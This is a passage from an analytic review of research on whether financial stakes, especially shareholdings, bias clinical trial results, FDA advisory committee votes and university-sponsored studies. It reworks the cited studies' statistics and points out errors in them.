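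None of the 244 trials with purely non-profit funding had an author who declared shares. The study can therefore compare shareholders with other researchers only when a company is paying, and no reanalysis of these trials can extend the comparison to shareholders whose work is paid for by someone else. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado tested whether the link differed by funding source and found no significant difference, but that test can't reveal much when one funding group contains no shareholders.

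### Who the shareholding authors were

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted a trial as having a shareholder if any author declared shares. That author could be a surgeon with options in the implant company or a company statistician in the middle of a list of twenty names. These two people have very different opportunities to influence a result and reasons for owning shares.

Many of the shareholders were probably company staff. Of the 148 company-funded trials, 113 (76%) had an author employed by the funder. At least 39 of the 74 trials with a shareholder must therefore also have had an employee author (113 + 74 − 148 = 39), and in many cases the two may have been the same person.

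Company employees listed as authors seldom appear to lead the trial. Of the 600 trials that Siena and colleagues studied, 354 had an author from industry, but only 27 had one as first author. So the finding on shares may be weak evidence about independent doctors who run a trial and own shares in the company.

The adjusted figures partly separate share ownership from employment. At least 39 company-funded trials had an employee author and no declared shareholder, and after adjustment, having an employee author was not linked to favourable results. If company control were the whole explanation, employees without shares should have produced favourable results too. An earlier study of heart devices found that papers with employee authors were more often favourable, but according to Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, that study, unlike theirs, didn't adjust for other ties.

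However, company-funded trials with shareholders among their authors may differ in other ways from those without. A young biotechnology company may give shares to everyone, while an older or privately owned one gives them to few people. In that case, having a shareholder on the author list partly indicates what kind of company ran the trial. Young companies may also be testing newer drugs, and a small company's failed trial may never reach a leading journal. The same pattern could also appear if companies that attract shareholders have better products.

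The choice of outcome could also explain part of the 3.53, if trials with shareholders used surrogate endpoints more often. These are measures such as a blood test or a scan that stand in for an outcome patients notice. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017), by the same two researchers, analysed the funding of these trials and linked the better results of company-funded trials mainly to surrogate endpoints. Their analysis of shares didn't adjust for the type of endpoint. However, a shareholder might have chosen the surrogate.

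The paper also contains at least one error. It prints a raw odds ratio of 2.51 for mixed funding compared with non-profit funding, but its own counts (47 of 117 favourable against 93 of 244) give 1.09. Comparing company-funded trials with mixed-funding ones gives the printed interval, 1.53 to 4.14, so the number probably ended up in the wrong row. The counts for share ownership reproduce the printed odds ratio of 4.54 exactly. The error is a reason for some caution about the row labels in the adjusted funding results, though neither odds ratio there differs detectably from 1.

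### Surgeons with stock options

An older study had an even more lopsided result. In *Conflict of Interest in Orthopaedic Research* (2007), Okike, Kocher and colleagues examined the abstracts of all 519 podium presentations at two annual meetings of American orthopaedic surgeons, in 2001 and 2002. Three surgeons trained in clinical epidemiology graded each abstract's findings as positive, negative, neutral or not applicable. The presenters had declared their own conflicts of interest.

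All 29 presentations by people with stock options were positive, compared with 394 of 465 (84.7%) by people without them. Positive findings were also more common among people who received royalties or had paid roles as consultants or employees. Presentations with research funding were positive about as often as those without it (93.5% and 91.8%). The association with personal but not institutional money in this sample fits bias from ownership better than bias from sponsors.

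Of the 465 presentations without stock options, 71 were not positive. At the same rate, four or five of the 29 presentations with stock options would not have been positive, so the whole finding depends on the absence of about four such presentations.

When Okike and colleagues analysed all the ties together, royalties and consultant or employee roles remained significant, but stock options did not. Stock options may have lost significance because of the method, rather than because they don't matter once other ties are held constant. Ordinary logistic regression can't produce a finite estimate for a group with no unfavourable cases.

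The method searches for the odds ratio that makes the observed data most probable. People without options had odds of about 5.5 to 1 in favour of a positive finding. The table shows what happens as the method tries larger and larger odds ratios for people with options.

| Odds ratio tried | Chance that one presentation is positive | Chance that all 29 are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 0.8% |
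| 10 | 98.2% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 99.5% |

Each increase in the estimate fits the data better than the last, so the search never reaches a best value. Software typically stops at an enormous number with an even larger margin of error, and the result is then not significant by the usual test. The statin study printed the odds ratio for one subgroup as "infinite" because one of the cells was empty. The crudest fix statisticians use is to add half a case to each of the four counts, which here gives an odds ratio of about 11 with an interval from 0.6 to 177. That interval is compatible with both no link and an implausibly strong one.

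The published counts are also inconsistent. The two groups total 494 presentations for every kind of tie, so the number of positive ones should stay the same too. Instead, it is 423 when the split is by stock options, 441 for royalties, 448 for consultants and employees, and 456 for research funding. Elsewhere the abstract gives 436.

This affects the reported p-value of 0.04 for stock options. A standard chi-squared test on the printed counts gives about 0.02. If 436 is the right total, the group without options had 407 positive presentations out of 465 (87.5%), and the same test gives 0.04. That suggests a misprint rather than a mistaken analysis, but anyone relying on the p-value should first check it against the tables in the full paper.

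### Lead investigators' ties of every kind

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined 190 papers from a random sample of drug trials from 2013. It looked only at first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions, and so excluded any company statistician listed between them. Its odds ratio rose from 3.23 to 3.57 after adjustment for funding.

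They coded a trial as positive if its results supported its main hypothesis about whether the drug worked. Of the 132 trials whose lead authors had a tie to the drug's manufacturer, 78% were positive, compared with 52% of the 63 trials without one. After adjusting for the trial's size, phase, comparator, type of endpoint and several other features, they found an odds ratio of 3.37, almost the same as before.

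Ahn and colleagues used a generous coding rule for trials that set out to show only that a drug is no worse than an existing one. They counted these trials as positive unless the drug did significantly worse, so a small trial could easily count as positive because it was unlikely to detect a difference. Lead authors had ties in 95% of these trials and in 64% of the rest, so the rule could have inflated the raw link. But the 3.37 figure comes from an analysis that adjusted for this difference in design, so the rule is unlikely to explain much of it.

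Ahn and colleagues also split the trials by funding. For ties declared by authors, the odds ratio was 3.36 in industry-funded trials and 2.53 in the others. The second figure is the closest any of these studies comes to removing company funding, but its interval runs from 0.42 to 15. Only about 19 trials without industry funding had a lead author with any tie, declared or not.

The study pooled every kind of tie, which is the main difficulty in using it to judge the effect of shares. Only 41 of the 397 lead investigators (10%) held stock, while 156 had consulting or advisory payments. Even if each of the 41 worked on a different trial, 91 of the 132 trials with ties had no shareholder among their lead investigators. The odds ratio of 3.57 therefore mostly reflects investigators who received fees, travel money or a salary.

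That makes the study some evidence against the view that shares have a special effect. It found a strong link between favourable results and ties that are mostly not shares, whereas personal fees had no link with favourable results in the 509 trials after adjustment. The studies may differ because they define ties differently. In 88% of the company-funded trials that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado studied, at least one author had received personal fees, so the variable does little to distinguish one trial from another. Trials differ more when only lead authors are counted.

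### Two studies of heart trials

Not every study finds a link. Aneja and colleagues (2013) examined 550 cardiovascular trials published in three leading journals between January 2000 and April 2008. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Authors’ Self-Declared Financial Conflicts of Interest Do Not Impact the Results*, 60.5% of trials whose authors declared a financial tie had favourable results, compared with 59.5% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.04, and adjusting for other factors didn't change this result.

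With 550 trials, the study was large enough to detect an effect. The counts give an interval of roughly 0.74 to 1.47, which doesn't overlap with Ahn and colleagues' interval of 1.7 to 7.7. Aneja and colleagues also looked at types of tie separately. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cite them as finding no link for stock ownership, and suggest that authors in those years may not have declared their shares.

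Aneja and colleagues found no link with the source of funding either, though other researchers have consistently found one. This may be because large heart trials in leading journals, which often count deaths and heart attacks under close supervision, leave less room for bias of any kind. Or something about the sample or the coding may have hidden both links.

A later study of the same field, *Conflicts of Interest and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Trials* (Riaz, Khan and colleagues, 2016), suggests the opposite. It collected 114 trials from about a decade. In 25 of them at least one investigator reported a stake in industry, and 23 of those (92%) had favourable outcomes. Among the 66 trials where at least half the investigators had a tie of some kind, 54 (82%) had favourable outcomes. But the two groups overlap, and the 92% needs to be compared with the rate in trials free of ties, which neither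 group provides. The study also didn't adjust for funding, so the 92% could reflect sponsorship alone.

### Shares that nobody declared

All these studies depend at least partly on what authors chose to disclose. Ahn and colleagues looked for undisclosed ties by searching the web, earlier papers, patents and a database of payments to doctors. Of the 186 lead investigators who had declared no tie, 34 had one. Counting these ties raised the funding-adjusted odds ratio from 2.94 to 3.57.

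The problem also occurs outside drug trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, the study of reviews of sweetened drinks, reported that 13 of 31 reviews had authors with undisclosed conflicts of interest. In the meat studies, only 33 of the 63 industry-funded papers declared a conflict.

Undeclared shares usually make the link between share ownership and favourable conclusions look weaker. In the invented example, 80 of 100 studies by shareholders and 60 of 100 by other people are favourable, an odds ratio of 2.67. If 30 of the shareholders, chosen at random, do not declare their shares, their studies move into the comparison group and raise its favourable rate to 65%. The odds ratio falls to 2.2.

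Non-disclosure can also raise the odds ratio if shareholders with unfavourable results are less likely to declare their holdings. Authors fill in the disclosure form when they submit the paper, by which time a failed trial may have made their options worthless. Nobody knows how often authors leave out their options for this reason. If ten of the 20 shareholders with unfavourable studies did so and all the other shareholders declared theirs, the declared shareholders would have 80 favourable studies and ten unfavourable ones, and the odds ratio would rise to 6.7.

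Disclosure has improved since the early studies. In 2009 the main association of medical journal editors introduced a standard form that asks about stock separately. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, recommends that papers disclose all authors' conflicts of interest, including shares and options. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Phase III Randomized Controlled Trials*, Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte (2024) checked authors' disclosures in 25 cancer trials against a US government database of company payments, with stock and ownership as a separate category. They aimed to measure how common the ties were, not whether they predicted results.

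### Why the studies disagree

Lundh and Bero attributed part of the disagreement between studies to confounding by company funding. Such confounding can explain why some studies find a link that financial ties don't cause, but it doesn't explain why Aneja and colleagues found no link even before adjustment, because it should have raised their unadjusted figure.

Under-disclosure might explain why the two findings differ. For a fair comparison, the 509 trials can be analysed in the same way as the heart trials, with all ties pooled. About 55% of trials with any declared tie were favourable, compared with about 37% of the rest, a raw odds ratio of roughly 2.1. If half of the trials that seemed free of ties really had one, that group's favourable rate would be about 46%, and the odds ratio would fall to 1.4, just inside the range compatible with Aneja and colleagues' result. Under-disclosure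 could therefore account for the difference only if it were very common and chance also played a part.

The amount isn't unreasonable for those years. Aneja and colleagues found declared ties in 75% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 99% in the later sample. The gap may reflect better disclosure, closer relations between doctors and companies, or differences between cardiology and medicine as a whole.

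Studies also disagree because some pool different kinds of financial ties. If shares affect conclusions and lecture fees don't, a study that counts both as "a financial tie" will report an average that depends on how many of the researchers it examined held shares. Pooling could hide a link in a sample with few shareholders, but it can't explain the strong link in Ahn and colleagues' study, where few investigators held stock.

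The studies also differ in how easy it is to get a favourable finding. Surgeons tend to present their successes at conferences, and when more than 80% of presentations are positive, there is little room for shareholders to have a higher rate than everyone else. A trial with a yes-or-no outcome such as survival can much more easily produce an unfavourable result. None of the studies recorded how much anyone's shares were worth, so they can't test whether a $200,000 stake goes with more favourable findings than a $2,000 one.

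Of these studies, the comparison within company-funded trials deserves the most weight, because it isolates share ownership by holding the type of funding constant, with few assumptions. But it uses a single sample from three journals, and an unknown number of the shareholders were company employees. Newer studies of industry involvement haven't repeated the comparison, because they have mostly measured affiliation, funding or all ties together.

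| Study | Tie measured | Adjusted for funding? | Estimate for favourable findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, regression | Shares in the funder, any author | Yes | Odds ratio 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) | Shares overlap with jobs and other ties |
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, company-funded trials only | Shares in the funder, any author | Yes, by comparing like with like | Odds ratio between 2.4 and 6.2 | Funding is equal but company control may not be |
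| Okike and colleagues (2007) | Stock options | Not reliably | 29 of 29 against 84.7% | Few option holders, and totals that don't agree |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any tie, lead authors | Yes | Odds ratio 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) | Only 10% of investigators held stock |
| Aneja and colleagues | Any declared tie | Raw figure shown; no link after adjustment for other factors | Odds ratio 1.04 | Depends on disclosure before the standard form |
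| Riaz and colleagues | A stake in industry, any investigator | No | 23 of 25 favourable | No comparison group free of ties |

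## Whether owning shares changes judgement or believers become owners

Even when their funding is the same, shareholders and other researchers test different products, so a difference in their findings could come from the products rather than the researchers. One solution is to compare how owners and non-owners judge the same evidence, which is possible when an FDA advisory committee votes. Another is to assign stakes at random, as experimenters can with volunteers, so that nobody owns a stake in something because they already believed in it.

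### Voting on the same data

FDA advisory committees are panels of outside experts, usually 11 to 13, who vote on questions such as whether a drug deserves approval. The agency can ignore their advice. Suppose the surgeon sits on a panel reviewing another company's implant. She owns $20,000 of that company's shares, and a colleague on the panel owns none. Neither ran the trial, so she can't have picked a weak comparator or scored patients' pain generously. If she votes yes and he votes no, they must have judged the same evidence differently.

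Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties with members who had none to any company the decision might affect. The intervals below are rough ones worked out from her p-values. The last column turns each odds ratio into a rate, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote the sponsor's way. (The sponsor here is the company seeking approval.)

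| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | Approximate 95% interval | Implied pro-sponsor votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.1 | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members with exclusive ties seem to favour the sponsor and members with shared ties don't. This makes financial sense, because a member with $10,000 in the sponsor and $10,000 in its rival gains little either way if approval helps one company and hurts the other. She told Relias Media, a health-care publisher, that another possible reason is that people with many ties may be more expert or more sceptical.

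However, the confidence intervals for exclusive and shared ties overlap almost entirely. A rough test of the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the data are nearly as consistent with the same modest link in both groups. It would be unwise to treat a member as safe from bias because she also holds shares in a competitor. Pham-Kanter worried that doctors might collect extra ties to disguise a bias.

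Ownership accounted for a quarter of the reported conflicts. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release about the study, lists an ownership interest in only the sponsor as one of the ties associated with greater odds of a pro-sponsor vote, but gives no odds ratio. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that advisory-board seats and ownership were most strongly associated with voting bias, which she attributed to the money at stake.

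The advisory-board figure counts against the idea that shares are uniquely harmful, since such boards often pay fees. Money alone probably doesn't explain the figure. A company is likely to invite people who already think well of its work, and a board member may have advised on the trial that the committee is reviewing.

Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, objected to how Pham-Kanter counted votes. She included every question put to a committee, such as whether a blood test is an acceptable endpoint, so meetings with as many as 17 votes carry far more weight than a meeting with a single vote on approval. Golec and Cooper put the average at five votes a meeting, although Pham-Kanter's own totals (1,168 questions at 379 meetings) give about three. The objection still matters because a member who likes a drug will probably favour it on several related questions, so those votes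 aren't really separate judgements.

### The studies that found no bias towards the sponsor

Earlier studies compared committee members with colleagues at the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns on drug safety, did this for drug committees in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). The FDA then paid a consultancy to extend their work. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) reports the new results alongside the original ones.

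For each meeting, both teams divided the proportion of members with ties who voted for the product by the proportion of members without ties who did. They then combined these ratios across meetings, leaving out unanimous votes. The figures are ratios of rates, not odds ratios.

| Members tied to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
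| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |

Members tied to the sponsor voted for its product slightly less often than their colleagues did, though chance could explain the difference. Ackerley and colleagues reported no evidence that members voted for their own financial interests.

The conflict with Pham-Kanter's result is smaller than it looks. If 60% of untied members vote yes, her odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to a rate ratio of about 1.15, just above the upper limit of 1.10 in the later study. Ackerley and colleagues also included members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in the sponsor group. If those members vote like everyone else, including them dilutes any effect of an exclusive tie. The sample was also small, with only 39 meetings that had both a split vote and a voter with a tie to the sponsor. At those meetings, tied members cast 29 votes for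 the products, compared with about 34 expected from their colleagues' votes.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed, but found a consistent link for members of the public who testify at the meetings. Counting the studies on each side would be misleading because they draw on many of the same meetings. Ackerley and colleagues reused 74 of the 76 meetings that Lurie's team analysed, and Pham-Kanter's study covers most of the same period. The studies disagree mainly because they count different votes and ties.

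### How little a committee member stands to gain

Federal rules keep advisers with the largest financial interests out of FDA advisory committee meetings. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, describes government-wide requirements that prohibit members from taking part in meetings that could affect their financial interests. The FDA can waive the prohibition, but only for interests up to a cap, which was $100,000 until the late 2000s and $50,000 afterwards. Of the 49 investments in sponsors that Ackerley and colleagues recorded, 45 were worth $50,000 or less.

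A committee's vote can still move a share price sharply. Golec and Cooper examined the five trading days around 322 committee decisions. The sponsor's shares rose by 4.4% on average when the committee voted for approval and fell by 14.2% when it voted against, leaving aside general market movements. For a member with $25,000 in the sponsor's shares, the difference between the two outcomes is about $4,600.

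But hers is only one vote among a dozen. Ackerley and colleagues calculated that excluding everyone with a link to the sponsor would have changed the outcome at 3 of 74 meetings, each time only by creating or breaking a tied vote. If her vote mattered that often, a dishonest yes would be worth about $190 to her on average. The surgeon with the 0.5% stake in her own company stood to gain $350,000 from a successful trial, and her decisions could directly influence the result.

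So if the payoff from owning shares biases judgement, we would expect only a weak link among committee members, and we can infer little about founders from it. If small shareholdings really do go with noticeably more pro-sponsor votes, the money is probably not the main cause. It is easier to imagine a member buying shares because she liked the company than voting for a drug to make $190.

### Whether members with ties vote better

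Some defenders of industry ties argue that companies hire the experts who know most. If so, removing those experts would make committees less accurate. Golec and Cooper tested this by comparing votes at meetings from 1997 to 2012 with the FDA's eventual decision on the drug and with investors' expectations. They concluded that conflicted members, and committees that included them, were more likely to agree with both.

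Their evidence for this is thin. Members with any conflict disagreed with the FDA's decision in 23.7% of votes, compared with 25.0% for members without one, and the difference was not significant. Whole committees showed the opposite pattern. Those with a conflicted member disagreed with the FDA on 37 of about 210 drugs (18%), compared with 28 of about 204 (14%) for the others, but this difference could also easily be chance. The two kinds of committee had almost the same rate of recommending drugs that the FDA then rejected (13 drugs against 12).

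Golec and Cooper also reported that conflicted members' votes for approval had about 40% lower odds of contradicting the FDA, after adjusting for how close the committee's vote was and how many conflicted members sat on it. Without those adjustments, their estimates imply a difference of only about 3%.

The most informative votes are those by members with ties to the sponsor on drugs the FDA later rejected, because biased members would be expected to support too many of these drugs. Golec and Cooper list 87 votes by members with sponsor ties, but their percentages imply that only 18 concerned drugs the FDA rejected. Three of those 18 votes were in favour, compared with about five expected at the rate for members without ties.

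Investors' expectations are a clever standard because the sponsor's share price should jump if a committee approves a drug that informed investors thought too weak. Committees with conflicted members made up 55% of the sample but produced 13 of the 31 approvals that surprised the market, or 42%. None of the 11 committees whose only conflicts were with the sponsor caused a surprise of any kind. This test would miss a bias that investors already expected, but Golec and Cooper reasonably replied that about 80% of the conflicts became public only when an official read them out at the start of the meeting. However, the difference between 13 surprising approvals and the 17 expected from these committees' share of the sample could easily be due to chance.

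The FDA's decision is a weaker standard, because the agency hears the committee's advice before it decides. If biased members change that advice and the agency follows it, their bias will look like good judgement. A more general difficulty is that a person can be both more expert and more biased than her colleagues, as in this invented example of three members who each vote on 100 drugs, half of which work.

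| Member | Votes for the 50 drugs that work | Votes for the 50 that don't | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member, no ties | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert, no ties | 46 | 4 | 92 |
| Equally expert, biased by a tie | 48 | 9 | 89 |

The biased expert votes for more than twice as many useless drugs as the unbiased expert. But she is right more often than the typical member, and a smaller share of her votes for approval are mistakes (9 of her 57, compared with 10 of the typical member's 50). Comparing her only with typical members would therefore suggest that ties improve voting. A fair comparison would be with how she would have voted without the tie, or at least with an equally expert member without a tie.

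*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), by Kyle and Camara, attempted that comparison. They proposed a structural model, a set of equations describing how members turn evidence into votes, to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias due to financial ties. They collected data on members' degrees, ages, fields and scientific output, and looked for ties in the members' publications and in official records. This is the right way to frame the problem, but their conference abstract reports no estimates. Such a model also depends on its assumptions about how skill affects votes.

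Golec and Cooper's report came from a law and economics institute whose board reviews all its reports, and the board at the time included a lawyer from Pfizer. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and readers can see from them how little they support the conclusion. Lurie's employer campaigned against drug companies' influence, but his team's results on sponsor ties went against what such a group might have hoped to find.

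### People choose their ties before they vote

Even when everyone judges the same product from the same data, the people themselves differ. The surgeon on the panel bought her shares before the meeting. Perhaps she had used the company's earlier implants and thought them excellent, or perhaps she generally accepts evidence that her colleague would call preliminary. Either could have led her both to buy the shares and to vote yes, in which case she would have voted the same way even if she had sold them first.

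The votes of members with ties to competitors suggest that attitudes of this kind matter. Their financial interests should have led them to oppose the sponsor's product, but in both within-meeting studies they supported it more often than their colleagues did. In one analysis by Ackerley and colleagues, they cast 95 votes in favour, compared with about 82 expected from the votes of members without ties. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Lurie's team suggested that having any financial tie may be a sign that someone is sympathetic to industry.

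The votes can be read in other ways. Golec and Cooper pointed out that a member who consults for one company may hope for work from others later, and being friendly to sponsors in general could help them get it. Approval of one drug may also make it easier for a competitor to get a similar one approved. But Pham-Kanter, who had data on more votes, found no detectable bias among members tied to competitors, which counts against a strong pro-industry attitude. Still, a direct financial interest in a competitor can't easily explain why members who had one voted for the rival product.

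A change in the law partly avoids this problem, because it removed ties for reasons unrelated to any member's opinion of a drug. In 2007 Congress limited how many people with conflicts could serve. Golec and Cooper found that until then, between 70% and 90% of meetings that voted on particular drugs had at least one conflicted member. The share dropped to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. If ties had been pushing members towards approval, votes for approval should have become rarer.

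They became more common, according to *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019). But the average member's expertise also fell sharply, and less expert members may find it harder to spot a weak trial. The comparison is also hard to interpret because committees began voting electronically at about the same time, instead of aloud and in turn, so members could no longer follow whoever spoke first. In addition, most of the conflicts that disappeared were with competitors, so even a strong bias among members with ties to the sponsor would have had little effect on the total. Where the type is known, 89% of conflicts involved a competitor and only 25% the sponsor, with some members having both.

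Cooper and Golec also looked directly at members' votes. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link with voting for approval. With a broader definition the link became negative and significant, so its direction depended on what counted as a conflict. An earlier version of the work, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, had reported "little significant evidence" that members vote for their financial interests. The published result on the narrow definition is closer to Pham-Kanter's than the debate between them suggests.

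A better test would follow the same person across meetings. If she votes yes unusually often on every company's drugs, she is lenient. If she does so only for companies whose shares she owns, general leniency can't be the reason, but she may have bought the shares because she already admired those companies. To rule that out, someone other than the owner has to decide who gets the shares.

### Stakes handed out by chance

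Experimenters can assign financial stakes to volunteers. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz showed people charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. He assigned some to be "farmers", who would earn more if the price turned out high, and others "bakers", who would earn more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned more for an accurate prediction. Nobody's prediction could move the price, so exaggerating gained them nothing, yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. Paying more for accuracy did not get rid of the gap.

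The farmers were chosen at random, so only luck could have made them more optimistic about wheat at the start. Their stake changed what they expected. This is close to the subconscious influence that Topol and colleagues feared in heart trials. It also suggests that telling researchers to be careful, or rewarding them for being right, may not be enough to prevent bias.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied a task more like an expert's job. They gave volunteers the same information about a company for sale, assigned them to the buyer's or the seller's side, and asked what the company was worth. People's valuations favoured the side they were on. This bias persisted in private judgements, even though the researchers rewarded objectivity, which suggests that the volunteers believed their figures and weren't just saying what suited a client.

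These volunteers had an affiliation rather than shares in the company. The result therefore supports the idea that interests bias judgement, but it isn't evidence that equity does so more than other interests. An employee or a consultant on a fixed fee could be biased in the same way.

In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas compared how people learn about goods they own and goods they don't. Owners reacted more strongly to the same information, becoming more optimistic than non-owners after good news but also more pessimistic after bad news. People's beliefs about goods they didn't own stayed close to what the rules of probability imply. The researchers traced the difference to attention, since owners watched news about their own goods more closely and gave too much weight to the latest item.

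The same pattern appeared in prices. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, a gap economists call the endowment effect. In these experiments, the gap doubled after good news and disappeared after bad news.

This complicates the case against shareholders. If owning shares affected the surgeon only in this way, she would be too enthusiastic after a promising trial and too gloomy after a disappointing one. Her published findings would be more extreme than other people's, but no more favourable on average. For shares to produce the one-sided pattern in the 509 trials, there must be another cause, such as the wishful thinking in Mayraz's experiment or the freedom to choose a comparator and leave a poor result unpublished. Hartzmark and colleagues' volunteers had no such freedom, because they received news they could not influence.

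The experiments establish the direction of cause, which no study of published trials or committee votes has done, but only for their own setting. The stakes were small, the volunteers were not specialists judging work in their own field, and no reviewer or rival would examine their reasoning. Peer review and training might restrain a researcher's wishful thinking, but a stake worth a year's salary, held for the several years a trial takes, might strengthen it.

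## Universities that hold shares in companies whose products they study

A university can own shares in a company while its staff test the company's product, even if none of the staff own shares. This is one kind of institutional conflict of interest, in which the interests of an institution or its senior officials could influence research done there. The findings on individual shareholders don't transfer directly to universities, because the person who scores patients' pain may receive none of the money the university makes from its shares.

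### How a university comes to own shares

University endowments often hold listed shares, but the shares most closely tied to research usually come from licensing inventions. Suppose the surgeon invents her implant while working at a university hospital. The university normally owns the patent, so a company needs a licence from the university to make and sell the implant. A new company has little cash, so it may pay with shares. The university can sometimes sell those shares years before the implant earns any royalties.

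*Equity and the technology transfer strategies of American research universities* presents university equity deals as a way to raise revenue and align the interests of universities, industry and faculty. That alignment helps when a university wants an implant to reach patients, but it is less desirable when the university's staff also have to find out whether the implant works.

A trial at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center is one example. Laurence Cooper had developed a treatment there that alters patients' immune cells to attack certain blood cancers. Singh, Srour and colleagues (2022) disclosed in *Sleeping beauty generated CD19 CAR T-Cell therapy for advanced B-Cell hematological malignancies* that MD Anderson licensed the technology in January 2015 to two companies, now called Alaunos Therapeutics and Precigen, in exchange for shares in each. Cooper and some of his co-authors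 also received shares because of the deal. From 2015 to 2021, Cooper was chief executive of the company that became Alaunos.

Alaunos supported the trial, which enrolled patients from 2016 to 2019. Cooper was one of the four authors who conceived it, and MD Anderson's own review board approved it. The authors declared an institutional conflict of interest and wrote that the centre had a plan to manage and monitor it, but didn't say what the plan required.

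The trial treated 14 patients and had no comparison group. Five patients responded, and after a year 21% were alive and their cancer had not progressed. The authors concluded that the method produces treatments that are "safe, cost-effective and with encouraging antitumor activity", though the paper contains no cost-effectiveness analysis. No patient had a side effect serious enough to limit the dose, but with only 14 patients the true rate of such side effects could be as high as about 19%.

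Researchers without shares also write hopeful conclusions about early trials, so the wording is not evidence that MD Anderson's stake mattered. The paper also reported that no serious adverse event was directly attributable to the treatment. That attribution required judgement, and because the trial ran at a single centre, there was no site without a stake for comparison.

### How a university's stake could influence a study

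Suppose the surgeon's university takes 5% of the implant company. As in the earlier example, the company will be worth $80 million if the trial succeeds and $10 million if it fails, so the university's shares will be worth either $4 million or $0.5 million. Universities commonly divide licensing income between the inventor, her department and central funds. If each receives a third, the inventor alone gets as much of the $3.5 million difference as her whole department.

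| Recipient | Gain if the trial succeeds rather than fails |
|---|---|
| The surgeon, as inventor | $1.17 million |
| Her department | $1.17 million |
| The university's central funds | $1.17 million |
| A colleague who scores the patients | $0 |

The surgeon has a large personal interest in the result even if she has never owned a share. A rule that covers only researchers' own shareholdings would miss it. To remove the interest, she would have to give up her part of the university's proceeds or leave the trial to someone else.

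The university's officials have a weaker financial incentive than the surgeon. If the university spends $2 billion a year, $1.17 million is less than 0.1% of its budget. But officials may own shares themselves, and they control appointments, laboratory space and the handling of complaints.

Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, describe what can happen when a researcher's findings threaten an institution's income. Nancy Olivieri led a drug trial in Toronto and tried to warn of major safety risks. By their account, the University of Toronto removed her from her position instead of supporting her, at a time when the drug company, Apotex, was donating to the university's new medical centre. The case shows how officials might respond to a financial interest, but it isn't specific evidence about shares.

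University officials can also protect favourable findings when no company is involved. A collaborator suspected Stephen Breuning, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, of falsifying data. The university held a few meetings, didn't investigate his work at Pittsburgh and found no serious fault. Three years later the US National Institute of Mental Health concluded that he had committed serious scientific misconduct. Haarmann and colleagues attribute the university's conduct to concern for its reputation, a motive similar to an inventor's allegiance to her own idea.

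A university's shares could also affect its ethics review. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve a trial on people, and most members of a university's review board work for the university. They may hesitate to stop a trial that their employer hopes will succeed. This mainly endangers patients, since the board doesn't score pain or analyse data, but a lenient board might also approve a comparison that makes the implant look better than it is.

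A nurse who assesses patients might, out of loyalty, want her hospital's invention to do well even though she gains nothing from it. But she can only favour the hospital's shares if she knows about them, and nobody in a large institution knows about every holding. Haarmann and colleagues use a definition of institutional conflict that counts only the interests a researcher is aware of. A stake she has never heard of could still influence her indirectly, through a department head who knows about it and makes clear that he wants the product to succeed.

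The closest evidence on loyalty concerns services hospitals provide, not shares they own. Haarmann and colleagues cite a study of articles on breast screening, which found that authors who worked in screening were less likely than others to acknowledge overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Their jobs depended on screening, and they presumably believed in it too, so the study can't separate the influence of their institutions' interests from that of their own beliefs.

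### How common university stakes are

*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, the 2003 review that pooled studies of sponsorship, states that about two thirds of academic institutions hold shares in start-ups that sponsor research at the same institutions. This widely repeated figure comes from a single survey by the Association of University Technology Managers, whose members handle universities' patents and licences. The association reported in 1999 that 124 of its 183 member institutions in the United States and Canada (68%) held such shares.

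The figure probably overstates how common these holdings were among academic institutions in general, because institutions that join an association for licensing managers are more likely than others to license inventions. It is also more than 25 years old. An institution with one small holding counts the same in it as one with many, and 27 of the 183 held shares in ten or more start-ups.

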